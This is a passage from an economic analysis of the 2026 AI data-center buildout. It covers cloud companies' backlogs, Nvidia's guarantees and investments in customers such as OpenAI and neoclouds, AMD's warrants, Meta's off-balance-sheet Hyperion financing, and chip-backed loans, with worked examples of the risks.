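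Economists have studied races like this in other industries. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole consider two firms that would each gain by adopting a new technology first. Each has a reason to move slightly earlier than the other, until the leader moves so early that being first is worth no more than being second. In *The Strategic Exercise of Options* (1996), Steven Grenadier uses similar reasoning to show that property developers who fear a competitor will build first may all build at once, even while demand is falling. Data centers also take a long time to build, so companies could overbuild in the same way even if each acts rationally.

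The AI boom differs slightly from a game of chicken, which is what Subhani calls it. In chicken, each side does worst when neither gives way. Here, a company whose rival builds is still better off building. If a glut reduced the profit when both build from 3 to 0, the game would become chicken, and a company that was sure its rival would build should hold back. If strong demand raised that profit to 7, both companies would be better off building, and neither would have reason to regret the race. Much of the disagreement about AI spending is about how much profit cloud companies will earn once all of their new data centers are open.

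### Tenants, existing businesses and pay

A cloud company that limits its building may lose a large customer. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025. That September, Oracle reported that its backlog had more than tripled to $455 billion. S&P Global (2025) attributes much of the increase to AI developers, including a commitment from OpenAI worth $60 billion a year. Anthropic could also move some of its work, since its models already run on several companies' chips.

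Some cloud companies own shares in the AI companies that rent their computing power, which gives them another reason to want those companies to grow. An ordinary investor would press a young company to spend less on computing. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this pressure disappears when the investor also sells the computing power. The incentive is real, but Grogan's wider claim that the most advanced models have become a commodity is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's growth in 2026.

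Alphabet also has a search engine to protect. Its search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first quarter and below the 15% analysts had expected. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes portfolio manager David Wagner on investors' fear that AI is taking business from Search.

*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, a 1982 paper by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, explains why established companies in this position may invest heavily. A monopoly usually earns more than two competitors earn together, so the established company has more to lose from a newcomer than the newcomer has to gain. Alphabet might be right to build AI that earns a poor return by itself if it stops people from leaving Google. Its search revenue is $63.4 billion a quarter, so it could lose a great deal by building too little.

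Executive pay probably encourages building too, but it can't explain much of the spending. Microsoft has for years linked part of chief executive Satya Nadella's share awards to cloud revenue. A new data center raises that revenue as soon as customers use it, while its cost reduces profit over many years. But at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of one dollar and already owns a large stake. He also controls most of the votes at Meta, as Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together do at Alphabet. Other shareholders can't outvote these founders if they dislike the spending, though they can sell their shares.

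### Evidence of demand

The latest results support the executives' claim that customers are waiting. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and by 103% in the third, when it reached $30.7 billion. Its profit margin rose to 36.2%. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew by 48% to $33.2 billion. In July, Microsoft had forecast growth of about 45% (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%*, 2026).

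凤凰网 reports that Microsoft's engineers found ways to free up computing power for customers, and that Microsoft charged more than it had expected for the use of high-quality models. If Microsoft had many idle servers, it would probably have to lower its prices. The high price Anthropic paid for short-term computing power in the same quarter is also useful evidence of demand, because it comes from a buyer.

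Google Cloud's growth rate overstates the demand for rented computing, because Google also sells systems built around its own AI chips. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, notes that these sales made a "meaningful" contribution to revenue growth. Unlike rentals, each sale is paid for only once.

High margins during a shortage are also weak evidence of what companies will earn after it ends. Wang and Chen (2026) conclude in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the largest listed infrastructure companies have substantial revenue and profits behind their valuations, while some other parts of the AI industry look more like a bubble. But they attribute part of those companies' strength to "bottleneck rents", the extra profit a supplier earns when customers have few alternatives. The capacity companies ordered in 2026 will reduce those rents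 when it opens.

AI developers are also competing with one another, and most of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and other uses rather than serving customers. A cloud company can correctly describe all of this spending as demand, since Anthropic pays for it. But much of it depends on Anthropic's need to keep up with OpenAI and Google, and it could shrink if investors became less willing to finance that competition.

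### How much of the backlog comes from two developers

Cloud companies also point to their backlogs as evidence of demand. In autumn 2025, Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion and Microsoft's was $392 billion. A year later, Microsoft's had reached $677 billion. Alphabet's total had reached $567.7 billion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, also covers Amazon and Oracle, and dismisses talk of a bubble because each of the four companies has a broad range of customers.

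But Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, cites reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic made up about half of the cloud companies' $2 trillion backlog. This is plausible because, by the developers' own figures, their purchase commitments came to about $930 billion in the first half of 2026, although some of that is for other suppliers.

The share varies between companies:

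- **Amazon:** Its backlog rose by 49% in the first quarter of 2026, to $364 billion. OpenAI added $100 billion to its commitment in that quarter, more than 80% of the increase. Anthropic agreed to spend another $100 billion in April, which would bring the total to $464 billion. These two deals alone make up 43% of that, and an earlier $38 billion contract with OpenAI takes the developers' share to about half.
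- **Microsoft:** It said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog. Anthropic's minimum payments, which Sean puts at $44.9 billion, are equal to another 7% of the September total.
- **Alphabet:** Anthropic's minimum payments of $121.3 billion are equal to about 21% of its backlog, or slightly less after subtracting what Anthropic has already used. A further $16.8 billion comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

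Evans is right that the other customers matter, since they have promised to spend more than $1.1 trillion even if the two developers account for half of the $2.33 trillion. But a decision to build more depends on new demand, and AI developers accounted for much or most of the jump in backlog at Amazon and Oracle. If OpenAI had not increased its commitment, Amazon's first-quarter backlog would have grown by about 8% instead of 49%.

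A backlog can grow because a cloud company lacks the capacity to deliver a service or because the customer doesn't need it yet (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Only a lack of capacity is a reason to build faster. New orders are also uneven. The value of Microsoft's new commercial bookings fell 12% in the September quarter because the year-earlier figure had included a large Azure order.

Investors already watch OpenAI for signs of trouble at its suppliers. On October 8, 2026, when the Financial Times reported a $20 billion gap between OpenAI's run-rate revenue and the figure investors had heard, Oracle's shares fell by 6% and CoreWeave's by 8%, according to intraday figures cited by Cape Fear Advisors. The gap reportedly arose because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to compare the two companies. The shares of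 these suppliers, which have large OpenAI contracts, fell even though OpenAI may not have lost any customers.

### When investors punish spending

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after it published its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Its quarterly capital spending had more than doubled in a year to $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations. Free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, after minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter.

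Part of that shortfall should be temporary. Operating income rose by 30%, but Alphabet had more money tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items. Rijo calculates that these changes reduced cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with a year earlier. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion.

But the fourth quarter will probably be worse. Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in that quarter to meet its forecast for the year. Its operations have brought in an average of $42 billion a quarter in 2026. At that rate, fourth-quarter free cash flow would be minus $21 billion to minus $31 billion.

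Investors had other reasons to sell. Search had grown more slowly than analysts expected, and an $8.7 billion paper loss on investments had reduced profit. Gerut quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who thinks investors objected to how Alphabet was paying for its data centers but didn't doubt that customers wanted them. Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares under a plan it announced in June.

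Microsoft published its results on the same day, but investors reacted very differently. Its stock rose, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, even though its cash capex had also more than doubled, to $39.4 billion. So investors don't seem to punish every large increase. They may have liked Azure's faster growth, and they may also have liked that total capex, including leases, was $45.2 billion when Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). We can't tell from the two share prices how much each of these mattered.

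A fall in share prices would stop a race only if the loss to companies were large. In the two-company game, suppose investors penalize any company that builds. With a penalty of 1, each company still does better by building, whatever its rival does. A penalty between 2 and 3 turns the game into chicken, in which each company prefers to hold back only if the other builds. The penalty must exceed 3 before holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

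Alphabet confirmed its 2026 spending forecast before investors had reacted to the results. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said more details on capital spending would come in the fourth quarter. Those details will be a better test of whether the fall in the share price has made Alphabet more cautious.

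## How chipmakers and cloud companies finance their own customers

Alphabet can fund most of its building from its own operations, even when shareholders object. OpenAI and most neoclouds have to raise money elsewhere, and much of it now comes from the companies that sell them chips and computing power. Analysts call it circular financing when a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees its own customers. The practice is legal and often sensible, but an order is weaker evidence of demand when the seller has helped pay for it.

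### Four kinds of support

| Form | What the customer gains | What the supplier gains | What the supplier loses if the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity investment | Cash it never has to repay | Sales and a share of the customer's growth | Its stake |
| Loan, lease or late payment | Equipment before it has the money | Sales and usually interest | The unpaid balance, less the resale value of the equipment |
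| Guarantee | Cheaper loans, or a landlord willing to build | Sales, and sometimes exclusivity or shares | The guaranteed amount, less what the asset fetches |
| Shares or warrants for orders | A discount that grows with the supplier's share price | A large order | Future orders, and any shares it has already handed over |

The least conspicuous way for a supplier to finance customers is to let them pay later. Nvidia gives some customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders. Partly as a result, its average time to collect a bill rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter, and customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

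An equity investment in a customer can make a supplier's accounts look better than its cash position. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, those products cost $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker has $2.5 billion less cash, but it reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns the shares. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker writes off the $10 billion. Its overall loss is only $2.5 billion, but its shareholders may have paid more for their stock because of the reported profit, which the write-off erased.

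The real cost of financing a customer's chip purchase is higher when chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the chipmaker has given up the full $10 billion.

### When supplier money creates demand

Financing from a supplier adds to demand only if the customer couldn't have bought as much without it. If other investors would have offered the same sum on similar terms, the deal mainly changes who owns the customer. It may also move an order from one chipmaker to another without changing total demand.

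After its record share sale in November, Anthropic could probably manage without its suppliers' money. But Firmus, an Australian neocloud, failed to sell its shares on the stock market, and Nvidia then discussed backing it, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang: neocloud demand is "off the charts"*. If Firmus uses that backing to buy Nvidia's chips, Nvidia will have created most of the demand itself.

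For now, the shortage of chips limits how much extra demand Nvidia can create. In August, Nvidia (2026) told analysts that it expected to grow by about 70% next year and that its customers' forecasts implied even faster growth than it could supply. During a shortage, financing one customer mostly affects who gets the chips. But Nvidia's largest guarantee covers buildings that will open from 2028, when the shortage may be over.

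### Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated Nvidia's sales at roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, so an investment of $10 billion per gigawatt would have covered more than a quarter of the cost of those systems.

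Nvidia and OpenAI never signed a binding contract for Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Nvidia warned investors in November 2025 that they might not, and press reports in January 2026 described the plan as stalled. In February, Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round alongside Amazon and SoftBank, reportedly without requiring OpenAI to install chips in return. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in March that Nvidia probably wouldn't invest the full $100 billion, because OpenAI was expected to go public.

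OpenAI kept its planned purchases after the change. In August, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, more than the 10 gigawatts in the original letter. So OpenAI seems to have wanted the chips regardless of the $100 billion. It still needed a landlord that could borrow enough to build the data centers to house them.

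### The Ohio guarantee

SB Energy, a developer owned mainly by SoftBank, plans an 8-gigawatt data-center campus on and around a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio. It will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI, which also owns shares in SB Energy, for 20 years. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to support the first 4.25 gigawatts and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026).

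OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would charge a landlord more for a loan that depended only on OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's promise lets them rely partly on Nvidia's credit. For example, cutting the interest rate on $40 billion of debt from 9% to 6% would save $1.2 billion a year.

The original proposal was much larger. In July, Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion and, separately, financing for $350 billion of its own chips, according to press reports summarised in Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on the morning of the reports. The cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default rose from $40,000 to $82,000 a year, based on the prices in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*.

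By mid-August the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Nvidia would guarantee less than $120 billion of OpenAI's lease payments, and Nvidia signed at $105 billion. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) links the reduction to investors' objections. Shareholders therefore had some influence over this form of spending, though they welcomed a guarantee about 30 times as large as all of Nvidia's earlier lease guarantees combined.

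Nvidia gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than a set amount. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the leases begin. The first phase falls in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

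If OpenAI stops paying, the main steps are these:

1. OpenAI misses its lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease.
2. SB Energy looks for a new tenant at the same price.
3. If it can't find one, it tries to sell the property.
4. Nvidia pays the difference between the guaranteed value and what SB Energy recovers.
5. Nvidia asks OpenAI to repay it.

Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed a building's value at $40 billion, OpenAI defaults, no other tenant will pay the old rent, and SB Energy sells the building for $28 billion. Nvidia pays the $12 billion difference and then has a claim on OpenAI for that amount. If OpenAI is bankrupt and its creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, Nvidia recovers $1.2 billion and loses $10.8 billion. If OpenAI instead defaulted after ten years of rent had reduced the guaranteed value to $20 billion, the same sale would cost Nvidia nothing.

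State of AI argues that OpenAI's promise to repay is worthless because it matters only when OpenAI can't pay. That is nearly right, but the promise could still have value if OpenAI missed payments during a dispute or a temporary cash shortage and later recovered. Nvidia can also take over the lease, or delay a decision for up to a year while paying some of the project's costs.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, stresses that Nvidia backs the value of the buildings and leaves the rent to OpenAI. But Nvidia says its support covers defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a residual value. The guaranteed value also includes power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. The size of the cap is consistent with this broader coverage. It works out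 at about $25 billion per gigawatt, while Bernstein's June estimate for physical infrastructure alone comes to about $19 billion per gigawatt of server power.

Nvidia's incentive is $150 billion to $200 billion in hardware sales each time OpenAI fills the site with a new generation of systems. Some of those sales would have happened anyway, at this site or another. But Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* notes that the deal also closes the largest campus in OpenAI's pipeline to AMD and Broadcom.

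If the guarantee brings Nvidia only a tenth of the sales from one $150 billion generation of chips, and Nvidia would otherwise have lost those sales, they would yield about $11 billion in gross profit at a 75% margin. That is enough to justify an 11% chance of losing the entire $105 billion. Later generations would add to the benefit. The deal could therefore be a good bet for Nvidia even if it adds little to total demand for chips.

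The guarantee doesn't pay for the chips themselves. OpenAI still has to finance those, and they will cost more than the buildings.

### Promises to neoclouds

Nvidia also promises to rent computing power from companies that have bought its chips. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, describes the promise as a guarantee to pay for a minimum portion of a data center's capacity, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of July, Nvidia had made $36 billion of these promises to neoclouds. If a neocloud finds customers who will pay more, it can rent the capacity to them instead, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. In some cases Nvidia then receives a share of the revenue.

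Suppose a neocloud builds 100 units of capacity and Nvidia guarantees to rent 40. If other customers rent 80, Nvidia might pay for the remaining 20 or for nothing, depending on the contract. If no one else rents any, Nvidia pays for 40 units of computing on chips it has already counted as sold. This arrangement could disguise weak demand more easily than any of Nvidia's others, because Nvidia reports the chip sale years before anyone knows whether the neocloud can find customers.

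The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for neoclouds. Parekh counts $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of equity. But Nvidia's accounts show that the $164.5 billion includes all $105 billion for OpenAI's campus. Without that $105 billion, the total is about $67 billion, including $20 billion of data-center leases that Nvidia expects to pass to other companies.

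Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports. By then, the most it could owe under them had risen to $118 billion. OpenAI's part was still $105 billion, so guarantees to other partners must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months.

### Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

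Cloud companies support AI developers mostly by buying their shares. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached commercial milestones. Google had invested about $3 billion by early 2025. In April 2026 it committed another $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets.

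Both cloud companies also signed Anthropic to large computing contracts, and Amazon and Microsoft have similar relationships with OpenAI:

| Investor and developer | Invested or promised | Developer's spending commitment | Investment as a share of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $33 billion | At least $110 billion | 30% |
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $43 billion | At least $121.3 billion | 35% |
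| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion | $250 billion (agreed in October 2025) | 5% |

Even if AI developers receive all the money that chipmakers and cloud companies have agreed to invest in them, they must find most of the money for their computing contracts with those companies elsewhere. The investors matter more in the early years than their share of the total suggests, because their first payments arrive quickly and the computing contracts run for much longer. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found in January 2025 that some partnerships required developers to spend a large share of the investment on the investor's own cloud.

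Whether suppliers' investments come back to them as payment for computing power depends on the developer. Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, so its customers were in effect paying for its computing power. OpenAI was still spending about twice its revenue in the third quarter, so investors' money must have covered much of the difference. Those investors include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are also suppliers.

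The cloud companies still have good reasons to invest in Anthropic. A stake helps Amazon and Google persuade it to use their chips instead of Nvidia's. They also profit if Anthropic becomes more valuable, and those gains can appear in their earnings before they sell any shares. But much of the money they have promised depends on Anthropic meeting its targets, so Anthropic may not receive it if sales disappoint, which is when it would need the money most.

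### AMD's warrants

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, encouraged OpenAI to buy its chips by offering stock instead of cash. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD granted it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages as it installs the chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

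All the AMD shares covered by OpenAI's warrants would be worth $96 billion at $600 a share, compared with about $26 billion at the price just before the announcement. OpenAI could sell shares as it earned them and use the money to pay for more chips. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, since they own a smaller part of the company once OpenAI exercises the warrants.

The warrants AMD gave OpenAI probably moved some orders from Nvidia to AMD. They may also have let OpenAI order more chips in total, since they act as a discount that doesn't appear in the list price. AMD's accounts should show part of that discount, because accounting rules generally treat warrants given to a customer as a reduction in revenue. Buying OpenAI shares normally doesn't reduce Nvidia's reported revenue.

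AMD's share price rose by about 24% on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's promise to buy from AMD therefore raised the value of the shares that would help pay for those purchases. If AMD's share price fell, OpenAI would earn fewer shares, the ones it already had would be worth less, and a missed order could push the price down further. AMD made a very similar agreement with Meta in February 2026, although Meta has far more money of its own.

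### Lucent and Nortel

Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest makers of telephone and internet equipment in the late 1990s, lent heavily to new telecom companies so that those companies could buy equipment from them. When many of the telecom companies collapsed, the suppliers lost both the loans and the customers.

| Company | Date | Customer finance and guarantees | Revenue over the previous year | Share of revenue |
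|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | September 2000 | $8.1 billion | $33.8 billion | 24% |
| Nortel | End of 2000 | About $3.1 billion | $30.3 billion | 10% |
| Nvidia | July 2026, plus the August guarantee | $164.5 billion | About $303 billion | 54% |

Nvidia's figure is the largest even relative to revenue, and it excludes the company's equity stakes. But the comparison overstates Nvidia's exposure, because Lucent's customers used its credit mainly to buy equipment immediately, whereas most of Nvidia's total is a maximum that takes effect in stages from 2028 and then falls over 20 years. A default would also leave Nvidia's partners with buildings and power connections that another tenant might use.

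The biggest difference between Nvidia and Lucent is profit. Lucent earned about $1.2 billion in its 2000 fiscal year, so its commitments equaled nearly seven years of profit. Nvidia earned $54 billion in one quarter, excluding gains on its investments. At that rate, about nine months of profit would cover the full $164.5 billion.

Customer finance can also distort sales figures, as it did at Lucent. The company agreed to provide up to $2 billion of credit to Winstar, a young telecom company that went bankrupt in 2001. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment too early, and sometimes equipment it didn't need at all, to increase Lucent's reported revenue. Nobody has shown that Nvidia is doing anything similar, and its customers are complaining about a shortage of chips, but demand from Lucent's customers also looked real while the credit lasted.

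### Real demand and shared losses

Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is circular financing by the usual definition, since Nvidia is backing a customer that buys its products. Huang rejected that description when Nvidia signed the guarantee, saying "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." Whether the deal is circular matters less than how much of the demand depends on such support and what happens if the customers fail.

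Critics worry that Nvidia creates some of its own sales by investing in its customers. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, asks whether the investment or the revenue came first. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, it added a net $31.0 billion to its stakes in private companies and reported $177.8 billion of revenue. Even if those companies had spent all of that investment on Nvidia's products, the spending would have made up only 17% of its revenue.

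That calculation leaves out purchases financed with the help of Nvidia's guarantees, Nvidia's investments in listed companies, and money from its older investments that customers were still spending. But the $31.0 billion can't all have gone on Nvidia's chips. Hyperscalers alone spent $91.8 billion with Nvidia in the same six months, and they don't need its help to borrow. Most of Nvidia's current revenue therefore can't come from money it supplied.

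Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* cites high rental prices for AI processors as a sign that developers' demand still exceeds supply. Kress also expects AI labs to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, so about three quarters would come from other customers.

Supplier finance is common outside AI. Carmakers and farm-machinery makers have lent to their customers for decades, and the borrowers usually do want the car or tractor. But those lenders spread their loans over many customers, while Nvidia's largest guarantee depends on one tenant at one site.

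Strong demand in 2026 is also weak evidence of what an Ohio data center will be worth in 2032. OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for computing power was weak, and the buildings would then be hard to lease or sell. On a guaranteed value of $105 billion, Nvidia would lose $10.5 billion if the buildings sold for 10% less than that in a healthy market, and $63 billion if they sold for 60% less in a glut.

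If a glut happened one year in ten and was unrelated to OpenAI's finances, the average loss after a default would be about $16 billion. If four out of five defaults came during a glut, the average would be $52.5 billion. In the second case, an investor who assumed the two risks were unrelated would underestimate the average loss by more than two-thirds.

Nvidia would have other losses at the same time. Its equity stakes were worth nearly $100 billion in July, and many are in companies that need AI spending to continue. Neoclouds would ask it to rent the capacity they couldn't fill, and some customers might not pay their bills. Its sales and profits would also be falling, so earning enough to cover its commitments in 2026 could take much longer than nine months.

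Nvidia has also promised to buy $279 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, mainly for products it has not yet sold. That is more than two and a half times the Ohio guarantee, and nearly all of it is due by January 2029. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, sometimes at a cost.

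## How loans and share sales spread the risk to outside investors

Nvidia's guarantees help its customers borrow, but most of the money they borrow comes from bond funds, insurers, banks and private lenders. In 2026 the largest cloud companies borrowed heavily from the same investors. Someone who has never bought a technology share may therefore have money in data centers through a pension or a life insurance policy.

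### From profits to borrowing

Hyperscalers used to build data centers mostly with cash from their other businesses. Between 2020 and 2024, the five largest sold an average of about $28 billion of US bonds a year, according to Bank of America figures in 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高! AI超级周期迈入“资本即算力”新阶段* (2026). They sold $121 billion in 2025. Hyperscalers sold nearly $220 billion in 2026 through mid-August.

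Advisers to the New York Fed (2026) said in May that these companies increasingly need more cash than they generate. The four largest spenders' combined free cash flow was still positive over the latest twelve months, but it also has to cover dividends and share buybacks.

Published totals for AI borrowing differ because they cover different borrowers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) counts only hyperscalers' AI-related bonds and forecasts more than $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026) also includes data-center developers and counts almost $368 billion by late October, more than six times the figure a year earlier. The Federal Reserve's measure is the broadest, with more than $680 billion of new debt for AI computing by October,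 compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

The two central banks also give different figures for AI's share of the bond market. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers at about 8% of investment-grade issuance, meaning new bonds from companies that rating agencies consider fairly safe. The Fed puts AI computing at about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed includes more AI borrowers and leaves banks and other financial companies out of the total, so both figures can be right.

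Even the Fed's measure leaves out some private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers outside banks and the public bond market. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed counts private securities that large institutions can trade with one another but excludes deals placed directly with a few investors. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that private credit funds had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI companies, up from almost nothing a few years earlier.

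Leases and purchase contracts are larger than any of these debts. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have about $800 billion of ordinary debt. They also have more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay commitments and guarantees, according to the Fed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt this $3 trillion total from the companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4% of it. Most of the rest is what the seven companies will pay for their own buildings and equipment.

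The $3 trillion is a sum of payments due over many years, so it is a lighter burden than $3 trillion of debt today. For example, rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion under the Fed's method, but for a company that could borrow at 5%, it is equivalent to about $12.5 billion of debt today.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a company can get a data center without reporting the construction loan as its own debt. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture owns the campus, whose buildings, power equipment and cooling systems were expected to cost about $27 billion, not including chips.

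Meta contributed the land and the unfinished construction. Blue Owl's side raised most of its money through a separate company that sold about $27 billion of bonds, reportedly including $18 billion to the bond manager Pimco. Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus when it is ready, and the venture will use the rent to pay the bondholders.

The first leases last only four years, although Meta can extend them, while the last of the bonds come due in 2049. Lenders therefore needed more than Meta's promise to pay rent, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, the guarantee covers any shortfall up to a cap.

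Under US accounting rules, Meta would have to report the venture's debt as its own if it controlled the decisions that matter most to the venture's results and bore a significant share of the gains or losses. The guarantee clearly exposes Meta to losses, but Meta maintains that it doesn't control those decisions. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, identified this as an especially difficult judgment in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts.

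Even after Meta's lease begins, the company has to record on its balance sheet only the rent for the years it is reasonably certain to stay, which could be as few as four. It adds a guarantee payment only if it will probably have to make one.

Meta pays for this flexibility. The Hyperion bonds yielded about 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt. Later the same month, Meta sold 30-year bonds in its own name that yielded only 0.98 points more than government debt, according to IESE Insight. On $27 billion, the difference is about $340 million a year.

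The deal transfers less risk than the 80% stake suggests. If Meta abandons the campus early, it will bear much of the loss as long as it is solvent. Bondholders lose money mainly if the shortfall exceeds the cap, if Meta can't pay, or if the campus loses its value after the guarantee ends but before they are repaid. The Fed makes a similar point about these arrangements in general, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). It says large technology companies may end up absorbing weaker partners' losses, so their real exposure is greater than their balance sheets suggest.

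### Loans against chips

A data-center building can serve tenants for decades, but its chips may be outdated in a few years. Feeley (2026) worries in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that private lenders have accepted collateral that loses value so quickly, and thinks the US government will end up with the risk. Lenders try to protect themselves by requiring fast repayment and lending against a customer's contract as well as the chips.

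CoreWeave's filings describe how such a loan works. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to buy the chips and hold the customer's contract. The subsidiary draws the loan in stages as it buys equipment, and pledges both the chips and the contract to the lenders. When the customer pays, the money covers running costs and loan payments before CoreWeave can take any of it. CoreWeave also guaranteed its early loans of this kind, so the lenders could seek repayment from the parent company if the subsidiary failed.

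These loans became much cheaper as lenders grew used to them. In 2023, CoreWeave arranged a $2.3 billion facility at 9.62 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending. In July 2025, it borrowed $2.6 billion at four points above SOFR, even though the loan paid for equipment to serve OpenAI, which has no investment-grade rating. CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, which aren't secured by chips, paid 9% or more that year.

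In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave made an operating profit of $52 million but owed $311 million in interest. A company in that position depends on new capacity opening on time, because its loan payments start before the equipment brings in any rent.

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of equipment and borrows $800 million of the cost at 9%. It repays the loan in five annual payments of $206 million, including interest. Its customers pay $350 million a year in rent, and it spends $80 million a year on electricity, space and staff.

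| Rental income | Rent | Left after running costs | Loan payment | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $350 million | $270 million | $206 million | +$64 million |
| Down 20% | $280 million | $200 million | $206 million | −$6 million |
| Down 40% | $210 million | $130 million | $206 million | −$76 million |

With full rent, the neocloud has $1.31 for every dollar it owes that year, a ratio lenders call debt-service coverage. The ratio falls below one if rent drops by slightly more than 18%, because the running costs and the loan payment don't fall with the rent.

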